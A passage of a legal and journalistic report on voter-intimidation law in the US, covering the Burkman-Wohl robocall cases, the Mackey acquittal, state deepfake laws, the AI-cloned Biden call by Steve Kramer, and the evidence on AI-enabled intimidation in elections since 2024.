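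If private suits ended, enforcement of Section 11(b) would depend on the Justice Department. That would be a particular problem when voters accuse the federal government itself of intimidation. In September 2026, according to Tolle, the NAACP and other groups sued to stop the Trump administration from sending law enforcement officers to intimidate voters in the midterms (*NAACP et al v. DHS et al*). The Klan Act is a partial substitute because it expressly allows injured people to sue, but only over a conspiracy.

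### Burkman and Wohl, from the call to the settlement

In January 2019 Wohl drafted a prospectus for investors that described using social media to persuade Democratic groups, including Black voters, not to vote. By the summer of 2020 he and Burkman had settled on a robocall. Burkman sent a $1,000 cheque to Message Communications, a dialling company, and Wohl found a Black voice actress on Craigslist and paid her $250.

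The calls went to 85,307 numbers on August 26. The actress introduced herself as Tamika Taylor of Project 1599, a "civil rights organization". Her name resembled one that news outlets had mistakenly given to the mother of Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police had shot dead that March. Project 1599 echoed the 1619 Project, the *New York Times* series on slavery. The actress warned listeners not to be "finessed into giving your private information to the man". The recording included Burkman's and Wohl's names, and phones displayed Burkman's own number, but both men denied responsibility when CNN asked.

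The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a group that encourages Black Americans to vote, and several recipients sued on October 16. Twelve days later, and six days before the election, Marrero ordered the corrective call. None of the other proceedings produced a result before people voted.

Recipients of the same recording testified to different reactions. Andrea Sferes, who had medical debt, worried about debt collectors. Gene Steinberg, who had an old conviction for a nonviolent crime, said the call "profoundly scared" him. He had planned to vote by mail to avoid Covid but voted in person, and later took his name off the electoral roll so that nobody could use his details to intimidate him again. Others were furious. Burkman and Wohl argued that nobody had suffered harm because all the plaintiffs had voted, but Marrero held that Section 11(b) also forbids failed attempts.

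New York's attorney general, Letitia James, joined the suit in 2021. Message Communications settled with her for $50,000 and agreed to screen its customers and their election robocalls, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. In March 2023 Marrero found Burkman and Wohl liable on every claim without a trial. They settled in April 2024, a week before a jury was due to decide what they owed. They accepted a judgment of $1 million, rising to $1.25 million if they failed to pay $105,000 by the end of the year, according to Law & Crime's *KKK Act suit against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman set to end*. Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* puts the amount they actually had to pay at $393,000. The agreement bars them for eight years from knowingly sending mass messages that use false information to deter voters.

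Ohio avoided the question of intimidation by charging the pair with telecommunications fraud. They pleaded guilty in October 2022. The judge fined them $2,500 each and sentenced them to two years' probation, six months of wearing a GPS ankle bracelet and 500 hours of registering voters in Washington, DC, according to Michigan Public.

The FCC avoided the question too. Its staff identified 1,141 of the pair's calls to mobile phones and found no sign that the recipients had agreed to receive them. That was enough to violate the TCPA, whether or not the message was false. The FCC (2023) fined the pair $5,134,500, or $4,500 a call, and rejected their claims that political calls were exempt and that the dialling companies were to blame. As with most such fines, there is no sign that the government has collected it.

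### How Michigan narrowed its law

Nearly 12,000 of the calls went to Detroit residents. In 2020, Michigan charged both men with four felonies under its election and computer-crime laws. They spent almost five years trying to have the charges dismissed.

In *People v Burkman* (2024), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that the robocall was not a "menace". A menace can be non-physical, but the victim must believe that the speaker will carry out the harm or cause someone else to. The recording warned of what police, credit card companies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would do, and Burkman and Wohl controlled none of them.

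The majority did think the call fell under "other corrupt means or device", which it took to mean any depraved or immoral scheme to influence or deter voters. But a phrase that broad could also cover speeches, flyers and campaign buttons, which the First Amendment protects, so the justices narrowed it. When the only conduct at issue is protected speech, prosecutors must now show that the speech was intentionally false, that it related to "voting requirements or procedures", and that the speaker was trying to deter or influence a vote.

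Justice Zahra, joined by one colleague, objected that the majority had read the law too broadly and then invented a test to save it. He would have required a promise or threat to do something to the voter. The majority pointed out that his reading would allow a robocall falsely announcing that the polls would close three hours late.

The case went back to the state's Court of Appeals, which ruled two to one in December 2024 that it could continue. The majority inferred from the men's lies about having sent the call that they knew it was false, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024). They also held that a warning about the consequences of voting by mail relates to voting procedure. Judge Redford (2024) disagreed in *People v Burkman*. He called the robocall "worthy of contempt" but thought that procedures meant deadlines, opening hours and ways of casting a ballot,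 and that the call dealt only with consequences.

Redford's distinction matters because frightening messages are usually about the consequences of voting. On his reading, Michigan could punish someone who gave voters the wrong date but not someone who told them that voting would get them arrested. But the robocall fits the test better than he allowed, because it said officials would put postal voters' details in a public database, which is a claim about procedure.

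The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest on August 1, 2025, to charges carrying up to five or seven years each, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). On December 1 the judge sentenced them to one year's probation. They had reached the deal with the judge, without the prosecutors, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). More than five years after the call, neither Ohio nor Michigan had sent them to prison.

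### Was the robocall a true threat?

The Supreme Court defines a true threat as a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. Jokes and exaggeration don't count. In 1969, for example, the justices threw out the conviction of a war protester who had said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson.

Marrero read "true threat" broadly enough to cover the robocall. The Second Circuit, the appeals court above his, had described a true threat as something a reasonable recipient would take as "a threat of injury", and he reasoned that arrest and debt collection are injuries.

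The Michigan justices were not persuaded. The Second Circuit case involved a blogger who had written that three judges should die, which is a threat of physical harm in any sense. The justices also pointed to an earlier Second Circuit decision, which held that warning someone of danger from a third party is not a threat, even if the warning causes fear. No appeals court has resolved the disagreement, because Burkman and Wohl gave up their right to appeal when they settled.

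The Michigan view is closer to the Supreme Court's definition, which mentions violence. If courts adopt that view, very few false warnings will count as true threats, since an organiser who writes that immigration officers are waiting at the polls doesn't control the officers. The racist texts of November 2024 come closer to being true threats, because the senders told recipients that someone was coming to collect them.

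Prosecutors must also prove the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado had convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court held that the state also had to show at least recklessness, meaning that he knew others might well see the messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

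*Counterman* came three months after Marrero's ruling, which had asked only how a reasonable recipient would react. It was a criminal case, but Justice Barrett, who dissented, thought its rule would apply in civil cases too. If she is right, plaintiffs who rely on the true-threat category will have to prove more under Section 11(b) than its text requires. That higher standard would probably not have changed the outcome for Burkman and Wohl, because Marrero also found that their emails showed intent, including one in which Burkman rejoiced at "angry black call backs".

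Marrero's second argument does not depend on calling the robocall a threat. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices could not agree on a single reason. Justice Breyer thought the government has more freedom to punish lies about facts that are easy to check. Marrero held that the robocall contained such lies and that the government's interest in free elections justified punishing them. This reasoning is close to that of the Michigan justices, and it looks like the safer basis for future cases about false warnings.

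### Why Douglass Mackey's conviction fell

Douglass Mackey deceived voters without frightening them. He posted on Twitter as Ricky Vaughn and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. That November he posted two images, one of them in Spanish, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and shared a third. A jury convicted him in 2023 under Section 241, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

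Before the trial a different judge, Nicholas Garaufis, had rejected Mackey's free-speech defence. Like Marrero, he relied on *Alvarez*, according to *First Amendment Recent Case*, a Harvard Law Review note. Section 241 covers only conspiracies, so the government also had to prove that Mackey had agreed with other people to stop citizens from voting, and the appeals court decided the case on that issue.

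In *United States v. Mackey* (July 2025), the Second Circuit unanimously reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal because the evidence was too thin. Members of three private Twitter groups had discussed fake voting instructions, but Mackey had left two of the groups before most of that discussion. He still belonged to the third, the War Room, but had posted nothing there for two weeks, and he testified that he had muted it because it produced over 600 messages a day. The government had no direct evidence that he had seen the dozen relevant posts. He had downloaded his images from 4chan, a public message board.

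The judges did not decide whether Section 241 covers lies about how to vote, or whether the First Amendment protects such lies. Both sides accepted that someone who posts the same images alone does not violate Section 241. Under the Michigan test, by contrast, Mackey's images would clearly be punishable. Even Redford gave the vote-by-text lie as an example of what the state may punish. No federal law plainly forbids a person acting alone from lying to voters about how to vote, though members of Congress have repeatedly proposed one.

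### State laws on election deepfakes

More than twenty states have passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections. Some ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election, and others require a label.

Courts have been skeptical of bans on election deepfakes. California passed one in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Kohls sued, and within weeks Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He accepted that deepfakes could do harm but thought the state had used "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

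Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge by Kohls and a state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge found that the law didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. Neither finding settles whether the law is constitutional. X, formerly Twitter, filed its own challenge that April.

These laws would do little against intimidation campaigns even if they survived, because most of them protect candidates from fake depictions. They were written for cases like the fake Biden call. A threatening text doesn't depict anyone, and neither does the synthetic voice of an invented county clerk.

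### Free speech and the right to vote

Civil libertarians worry about giving officials power to judge whether election speech is true. Redford asked whether claiming that postal voting is "rigged" would also be a crime under his colleagues' reading. Falsehood can be hard to prove even in a flagrant case. A Michigan official testified that the robocall was untrue, but also that anyone could buy some of the information in the state's voter file. She knew of no police force or creditor that had bought it, and cheaper sources existed.

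Section 11(b) does not require intent, which is a further concern because honest people also give frightening advice. The Florida campaigner who told former prisoners not to vote if they were unsure of their eligibility might alarm a reasonable listener as much as someone trying to intimidate them would. Marrero answered that context separates the two. Mary Winter, one of the plaintiffs, had played the robocall to other people, but only to warn them about it. That distinction works well for a judge reviewing the facts afterward, but it may not reassure a volunteer who can't afford a lawyer.

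Voting-rights advocates argue that more speech, the usual remedy for false speech, can fail the people who get these calls, because an organiser can call the day before an election, when there is no time to correct the record. Replying is also expensive. The Detroit branch of the coalition pulled staff off its census work and spent time and technology worth $10,000 to $20,000 on countering a campaign for which Burkman and Wohl had paid about $1,250, roughly eight to sixteen times as much as they spent.

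They also point out that a lie about how elections work contributes nothing to political debate. The Michigan majority accepted this. So did the Supreme Court in a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, where it remarked that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The two sides therefore mostly agree about deliberate lies on when and how to vote. They disagree about warnings of what will happen to people who vote, which are the messages an intimidation campaign is most likely to use.

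### When each voter gets a different message

No court appears to have ruled on a voter-intimidation campaign in which a language model wrote a separate message for each recipient. The League of Women Voters' suit over the fake Biden call involved a single recording. None of the main statutes mentions how the organiser produced the words, so using a model is no defence, though it could change which laws apply and what the evidence looks like.

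An organiser who uses generative AI needs fewer accomplices. Wohl planned with Burkman and had an actress read the script. Someone working alone could now get the script and the voice from software, which cannot be a party to a conspiracy. The dialling company would not be a party either if it didn't know what the calls were for. Without an agreement between people, neither the Klan Act nor Section 241 applies. Section 11(b) and the state laws still would, which makes the dispute over private suits more important.

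Generative AI makes intent harder to prove under laws that require it. Michigan prosecutors would have to show that the organiser meant to spread a falsehood, but someone who asks a model for 85,000 discouraging messages and reads none of them may not know what they say. A prosecutor could argue that asking for false warnings is enough to show intent. The case would be weaker if the organiser asked only for something persuasive and the model invented a legal penalty. Recklessness, the *Counterman* standard, is easier to show, because a person who sends thousands of unread messages designed to worry people is clearly taking a risk.

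The organiser's instructions to the model could be as damaging as Burkman and Wohl's emails, because a request to scare Black voters in Detroit makes the motive clear. An AI company may have kept a copy of the instructions. If the organiser ran an open-weight model on their own computer, investigators would have to find the instructions there.

Tailoring can also strengthen a plaintiff's case. Burkman and Wohl's recording mentioned warrants and debts to everyone, and it reached Steinberg, who had a conviction, and Sferes, who had medical bills, by chance. A model using a data broker's file could send the line about warrants only to people with criminal records. Under Marrero's test, a judge considers how the message would look to a recipient who knows the context, which here includes the alarming fact that a stranger knows about their criminal record.

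But if each voter received a different message, the plaintiffs would first have to find one another. One voter might get an obvious threat, another a misleading notice and a third an accurate reminder about eligibility, and each might think the message was a one-off. In 2020 every recipient heard the same words, so one transcript was enough to decide the case for all of them. With varied messages, a court would have to examine a sample or rely on the organiser's instructions. Message Communications' promise to screen election robocalls would also be harder to keep, because a company can listen to one recording before it dials but not to thousands.

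## What happened to those behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire?

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, admitted ordering it, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge. The FCC fined him $6 million and a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, but he says he will pay neither. The three companies that helped deliver the call settled.

| Who | Proceeding | Result |
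|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | FCC settlement, August 2024 | $1 million penalty and stricter checks |
| Steve Kramer | FCC fine, September 2024 | $6 million, which he refuses to pay |
| Lingo Telecom | Voters' lawsuit, March 2025 | Dropped by agreement |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Voters' lawsuit, May 2025 | Settled, with a compliance plan |
| Steve Kramer | State criminal trial, June 2025 | Acquitted on all 22 charges |
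| Steve Kramer | Voters' lawsuit, November 2025 | $22,500, which he refuses to pay, and a nationwide ban |

The fake Biden call is the best-documented use of a cloned voice to keep people from voting, but it is an unusual intimidation case. Kramer chose his recipients by party, not by race, religion or another demographic trait, and sent them all the same recording. It relied on people believing that the president was asking them to stay at home, and it mentioned no violence, arrest or debt.

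### How Kramer made the call

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state voted early that January anyway. Biden did not put his name on the ballot, so his supporters campaigned to write it in. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden. Kramer says the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the call, and Phillips denounced it, according to Reuters.

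On the morning of Saturday, January 20, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI software. Seventy-six minutes later, Carpenter sent back two versions imitating Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer had included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, because it "gets people's attention". The voice said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump, and "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", although people can vote in both.

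Kramer gave the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. His list was in a file labeled as Democratic voters from February 2020. He told the company to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and to leave the message on answering machines too. By 7:12 p.m., about 34 hours after Kramer sent Carpenter the script, the company had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer said he paid $500 to have the calls sent, according to Reuters, which comes to about seven cents a call when Carpenter's fee is included.

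It is less clear how many people heard the message. Kramer told investigators he sent it to 5,000 registered Democrats. The voters who later sued said Lingo alone carried 13,235 calls, a figure the FCC did not verify. The FCC's order and the civil rulings do not identify anyone who stayed at home because of the call. The three voters who sued all recognised that the call was fake and voted.

The calls displayed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who led a group promoting the write-in campaign. Like Scott Rhodes, Kramer wanted a local number, and he found hers in the group's federal filings. Voice Broadcasting then added a closing line, in a different voice, telling people to call her number if they wanted no more calls.

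### How investigators found him

Sullivan's phone rang at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were due to start. The man on the line had just received a political call from her number. By about eight o'clock she had missed or answered ten more calls from strangers. When she called one back, a woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan left her dinner to start correcting the message and reported it to the state attorney general the next morning. Because Kramer had used a real person's number, investigators had a witness who learned of the calls within minutes.

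Kramer believed the false number protected him. On Monday he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the word "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call, according to Carpenter's sworn statement. But a traceback does not depend on the number shown, and the one state investigators requested led to Life Corporation and its owner, Walter Monk, whom the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) named publicly on February 6.

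On the same day, the FCC ordered Lingo, the phone company that had put some of the calls on the network, to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. The next day, 17 days after the calls, Life answered an FCC subpoena and identified Voice Broadcasting, which Monk also controlled, and Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer.

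The public found out later, on February 23, when Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording and that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days afterward. Pindrop, a voice analysis company, had concluded that ElevenLabs software produced the audio, but the software had many customers, so Kramer was traced through business records instead.

### Why the calls carried the top grade

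Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls an A, the highest attestation. The FCC's *Order* (2024) describes how Lingo let some customers show numbers that other phone companies had issued, and still gave those calls an A if the customer certified that it had checked the numbers itself. Life had signed such a certificate and had been a customer for 16 years. Lingo did nothing more to find out whether Life's own clients were allowed to use Sullivan's number.

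Lingo knew its customer but could not vouch for the number, which suggests a B rating under the standard definitions. A lower rating might not have stopped the calls, because carriers also consider other signs. But each company relied on the next one's word, and none of them checked with Sullivan.

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million in May 2024 and settled that August for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. Lingo admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls. Under the settlement, which binds only Lingo, the company may give an A grade only to calls that show a number it issued itself. It must collect documents proving who its business customers are, and it can't accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls. The grading rule closes the gap Kramer used, but honest customers who bring numbers from another company lose their A grade.

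### The $6 million fine

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, finding that he had meant both to defraud and to cause harm. He had tried to trick voters out of voting and had expected them to pester Sullivan. He made the case easier by telling investigators in an interview, "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately."

The FCC's staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The agency set a base penalty of $1,000 a call, then doubled it to $2,000 because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. The legal maximum was $14,067 a call, or about $42 million for the 3,000 calls. The FCC had said that the proposed penalty was its first involving generative AI, according to Fortune (2024).

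Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of the proposed fine but never responded to it. He later told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The Justice Department has until September 2029 to sue him for the money.

### Why a jury acquitted him

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced the criminal case on the day the FCC proposed its fine. Grand juries had charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Court records named 13 recipients of the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The trial in Belknap County in June 2025 covered 22 charges, including 11 felonies that each carried up to seven years in prison.

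Kramer didn't deny ordering the call. His lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply, because the primary was a meaningless straw poll without the national party's approval. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the recording never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer (2025) wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, for the Associated Press, that the jurors "apparently agreed", but a jury does not have to explain its verdict, so their reasons are uncertain.

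Both arguments depended on the unusual status of that primary. A consultant who faked the voice of a candidate on the ballot, in a primary the party recognised, could not use either, so the acquittal is a poor guide to how a similar prosecution would end elsewhere.

Kramer also told the jury that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". The FCC's ruling on AI voices, 18 days after the calls, supports him. But he had asked Carpenter to delete the evidence, and he said nothing publicly until Carpenter had spoken. Someone trying to warn people might stay anonymous for a day or two to get attention, but would have no obvious reason to keep hiding once the story was national news.

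### Why the civil court reached the opposite result

The League of Women Voters, a group that helps people register and vote, and three New Hampshire voters sued in March 2024 under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws on political calls. They won because their case differed from the criminal case in three ways.

The civil plaintiffs had less to prove than the prosecutors, who had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. An acquittal means the state did not meet the higher standard, so a civil court can still find against the same person.

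The laws were different too. Section 11(b) covers failed attempts, so it made no difference that the three voters had seen through the call. One of the state laws forbids lying about where a political call comes from. It covers calls about a party as well as a candidate, so arguing that Biden wasn't a candidate would have been much less useful.

The most important difference between the two cases is that Kramer contested the criminal charges at trial but ignored the civil suit. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court enters a default and treats the facts alleged in the complaint as admitted, though the judge must still decide whether those facts amount to a violation. Kramer never made the straw-poll argument to the civil court, and nobody cross-examined a witness there.

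### Was it a threat?

The only detailed ruling on Section 11(b) in the case came before the default judgment, after Voice Broadcasting and Life asked Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the claims against them. They said the call was not threatening and that "At most, the call involved misinformation". McAuliffe disagreed in his *Order* (2025). He read "save your vote" as a threat that anyone who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, or see it count for less. He compared this with the false legal warnings in the Burkman and Wohl robocall.

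He identified a second threat in the claim that voting would help Trump. That finding is harder to defend, because campaigns constantly tell people that voting a certain way will help the other side. His first point is stronger, since losing a vote is a real injury and the warning was false. But the recording only implied that warning, and a listener could have taken "save your vote" as bad tactical advice. The Michigan judges' test for deliberate lies about voting procedure might fit this call better than the idea of a threat.

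McAuliffe also thought that Voice Broadcasting must have known what was in the recording, because it had noticed that the opt-out line was missing and added one. But he was deciding only whether the claims could go to trial, and no trial took place. On May 29, 2025, the court approved a settlement in which the two companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). This was not an admission that the call broke the law. The companies also promised not to intimidate voters and to adopt a plan for keeping such messages off their systems.

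### How little the judgment settles

In October 2024, McAuliffe had refused to enter a default judgment against Kramer, partly because the companies were still disputing whether the voters had a valid claim. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire also warned in its *Order* (2024) that courts should use such judgments only in extreme situations, because they prefer to decide cases on the evidence. The plaintiffs tried again after the companies settled.

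In a *Report and Recommendation* (2025) to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended ruling in the plaintiffs' favour. On the Section 11(b) claim, she relied on McAuliffe's earlier ruling and on the allegation that Kramer had admitted commissioning the calls. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024) had filed a brief opposing a default judgment on that claim and questioning whether private people can sue under the section. Saint-Marc noted that courts disagree about this and assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue. Kramer did not object to her report, so McAuliffe approved it in an *Order* (2025) on November 20, and Kramer lost his right to appeal.

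Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, and Saint-Marc tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the money depended on the Voting Rights Act, and she assumed that any ban available under Section 11(b) of that act would go no further than the one the TCPA allowed.

The League of Women Voters called the judgment a "critical precedent". The judgment shows that voters can win an enforceable order over a cloned voice, but other judges have little reason to follow a default judgment, since nobody argued Kramer's side. The hardest question about Section 11(b) also remains open. McAuliffe's March ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies' lawyers had contested it.

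The ban applies nationwide. Saint-Marc rejected the plaintiffs' broad wording, which would have simply told Kramer to obey the relevant laws, and listed five kinds of conduct instead. Kramer may not run deceptive robocall campaigns that frighten voters, show false numbers on election calls or lie about where political calls come from. He must name the sponsor of any recorded political message within its first 30 seconds. The fifth clause forbids faked recordings in election calls without the consent of the person imitated, but only if he uses an autodialer as the TCPA defines it. Under *Duguid*, that definition probably excludes calls to a chosen list, such as the fake Biden call. The other clauses would still cover a repeat of that call, but none of the five mentions texts or social media.

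Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted in Insurance Journal's copy of the story. The dates don't support that explanation, because the court entered the default in August 2024, almost ten months before the acquittal. The story did not quote him on whether he would obey the ban. In December 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would consider further action if he didn't pay. If he breaks the ban, they can ask the court to hold him in contempt.

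## Have AI-enabled intimidation campaigns appeared in elections since 2024?

Nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-enabled intimidation campaign in an election since 2024. AI became common in American elections between 2024 and 2026, but campaigns and scammers mostly used it to mock candidates or to mislead or steal from voters. The people who threatened voters and election officials in those years used emails, phone calls, ordinary texts and envelopes of white powder, and nobody has shown that AI helped them. The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that they didn't use cloned voices, but much weaker evidence that they didn't use AI to write threats, because a reader usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a text message.

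### What counts as a case

A campaign counts as AI-enabled intimidation only if AI produced its words, voice or pictures and the organiser meant to frighten people. The organiser must also have chosen the recipients because they belong to a group, such as supporters of one party, people of one race, residents of one town or people who do one job.

The intent condition is stricter than Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act as several judges read it, because the aim here is to count campaigns, not to protect frightened voters as a court would. Someone who forwards an alarming rumour to warn friends may scare them, but isn't running a campaign.

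The record should still include cases that involve only AI deception or only intimidation, such as an AI-generated recording that gives the wrong election date or a bomb hoax written without AI.

The fake Biden call of January 2024 comes closest to meeting all three conditions, though people disagree about whether the message was a threat or just bad advice.

### How anyone finds out

Most known cases became public because a recipient showed a message to a reporter. Journalists quickly noticed the racist texts of November 2024 because people in many states had received nearly identical messages. A few dozen threats, each worded differently, might never attract press attention.

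Fact-checkers can test a public video with detection software and by looking for the original upload. A text on one person's phone has no original upload, and a threat like "We know where you live" from an unknown sender may contain no claim they can check.

Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Schiff and Christina Walker of Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes. Most of its entries were satire, followed by attempts to damage someone's reputation and then by entertainment, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a review of the 2024 campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The database would not include written threats, even widely sent ones, because they are not deepfakes.

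Other trackers count falsehoods whether or not people used AI to make them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms on 12 platforms by October 26, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard did not say how many involved AI.

Voter hotlines are the source closest to the people an intimidation campaign would target. Election Protection, an American service in which trained volunteers help voters, has separate lines for speakers of Spanish, Arabic and several Asian languages. A volunteer can learn what was in a message and when it arrived, but usually not who or what wrote it. The hotline does not seem to have published call totals for the 2026 vote.

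Election offices report incidents to each other. In 2024 the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps governments with cybersecurity, collected these reports from October 21 to November 6. More than 1,000 people joined its online room on election day, according to its *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024). The racist texts began on the last day of the reporting period and went to private phones, which election offices don't monitor.

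AI companies can see what their customers ask for, so they can sometimes prove that a model wrote a text. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Editors published some of the stories without noticing anything odd. Such reports cover only the cases a company chooses to publish about its own customers, so they miss anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves.

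Hotlines, reporters and election offices are good at finding threats but poor at determining whether AI wrote them. Deepfake databases and detection tools are built for images and audio. A written threat generated by a private model and sent to a few hundred people could escape all of them.

### The 2024 elections

Before the 2024 American election, experts warned that a flood of deepfakes would mislead voters or discourage them from voting, but Tuquero found that it never came. False claims about postal ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly as plain text, old pictures out of context and video edited without AI. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

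Daniel Schiff saw no large last-minute campaign that lied about polling places and affected turnout. The fake Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The AI images that did spread mostly illustrated stories that were already popular, such as the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. That claim made people afraid of Haitian immigrants, and some of the images may well have frightened Haitians too. But the people who posted them were mostly repeating what politicians were saying openly. Nobody has shown that an organiser sent the images to Haitians to scare them.

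Foreign governments also used other methods. A Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 used actors in a video falsely accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the American intelligence office that tracked foreign influence operations, said in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" them. It thought foreign operatives would have to get round the tools' restrictions, avoid detection and reach the right people. Anyone organising threats with AI faces the same obstacles.

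Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024. They judged that about half were not meant to deceive anyone, and estimated that content similar to the deceptive ones would usually have been cheap to make without AI. The same reasoning fits an intimidation campaign that uses one script. It fits less well if the organiser wants a separate message for each recipient, but the review did not test this because it covered deepfakes, not tailored texts.

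Some people did threaten voters in 2024. In October, young people in Wisconsin, including university students, received texts that cited state election law and warned of fines and prison for voting in a state where they were not eligible. Students may vote where they study, but a first-time voter from another state might not have known that. Like Tan Nguyen's letter, the text could pass for a reminder of the rules. The senders had little need for AI because they sent the same short warning to many people.

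On election day, hoaxers sent bomb threats to polling places in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Arizona. *The Election Threats Trump Won't Talk About* (Crawford, 2026) reports that the FBI said many of the threats seemed to come from Russian email domains. That is weak evidence of who sent them, because people elsewhere can use a Russian email service. Crawford, a newsletter writer critical of the Trump administration, says the threats fell disproportionately on Democratic-leaning counties and Black communities. If so, the hoaxes were a targeted intimidation campaign. But nobody has reported evidence that an AI model wrote the emails, and an email of a few lines is easy to write by hand.

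The threats briefly emptied some polling places in Fulton County, Georgia, as The Washington Times (2024) reported that day. Georgia had record turnout, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA described only "minor" disruption nationally, according to Reinstein and Deliso (2024). Some voters may still have left a cleared building and not come back.

The racist texts that followed a day later meet every condition except the one about AI, for which there is no public evidence.

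A broader review by the Campaign Legal Center (2025), an election law group, describes what it saw as the main attempts to undermine the 2024 election. Activists made baseless claims of fraud and used them to justify purging voter rolls. Challenges to a voter's registration can be frightening, as the Florida cases showed, but the people who bring them usually do so through officials and under their own names. Because the voter then receives a real government letter, the organisers don't need a cloned voice.

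### Elections abroad, and 2025

The best-known AI content in other countries' 2024 elections came from parties that wanted attention. In Indonesia, the Golkar party posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The video may have frightened some older Indonesians, given Suharto's record, but the party was using it to ask for votes. Golkar also supported Suharto's former son-in-law, who became president. In India, people forwarded AI-made political memes to their friends on WhatsApp, according to NPR (2024).

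Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on elections, politics and social topics in 2024, Tuquero reported. The figure covers many countries, but only falsehoods that fact-checkers reviewed. A threatening WhatsApp message would not normally reach them, and in India and Indonesia much political discussion takes place in private chats.

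Americans voted in relatively few large races in 2025. Just before that November's elections, the Center for Internet Security warned officials that political violence was at its highest since the 1970s, according to *'Highly volatile' threat landscape for November elections, new assessment finds* (Katersky, Pezenik and Margolin, 2025). The bulletin was a forecast, so it does not show what happened in the elections. For 2025, and for most elections abroad, the public evidence is too thin to say confidently whether AI-enabled intimidation campaigns appeared.

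### AI in the 2026 midterms

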